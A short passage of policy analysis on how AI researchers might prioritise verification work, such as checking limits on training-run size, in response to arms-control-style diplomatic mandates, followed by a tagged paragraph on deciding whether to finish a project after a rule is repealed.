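Researchers have reason to be more cautious about following demand from diplomacy until governments give negotiators a mandate. An AI equivalent of the 1994 mandate for the test-ban talks would name a limit, such as a maximum size for training runs, and instruct negotiators to agree on how to check compliance. Engineers working on network taps would then have a strong reason to drop other projects. The current dialogue gives that reason mainly to people who can define incidents or compare tests.

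After a repeal, researchers should look for another user before they abandon the method. If there is none, they should weigh only the remaining work against the expected benefit of finishing. For example, a team might have two months left on a two-year project and see a one-in-ten chance that a later government restores the rule. Finishing is worthwhile if the tool would be worth more than twenty months of the team's work under a restored rule.
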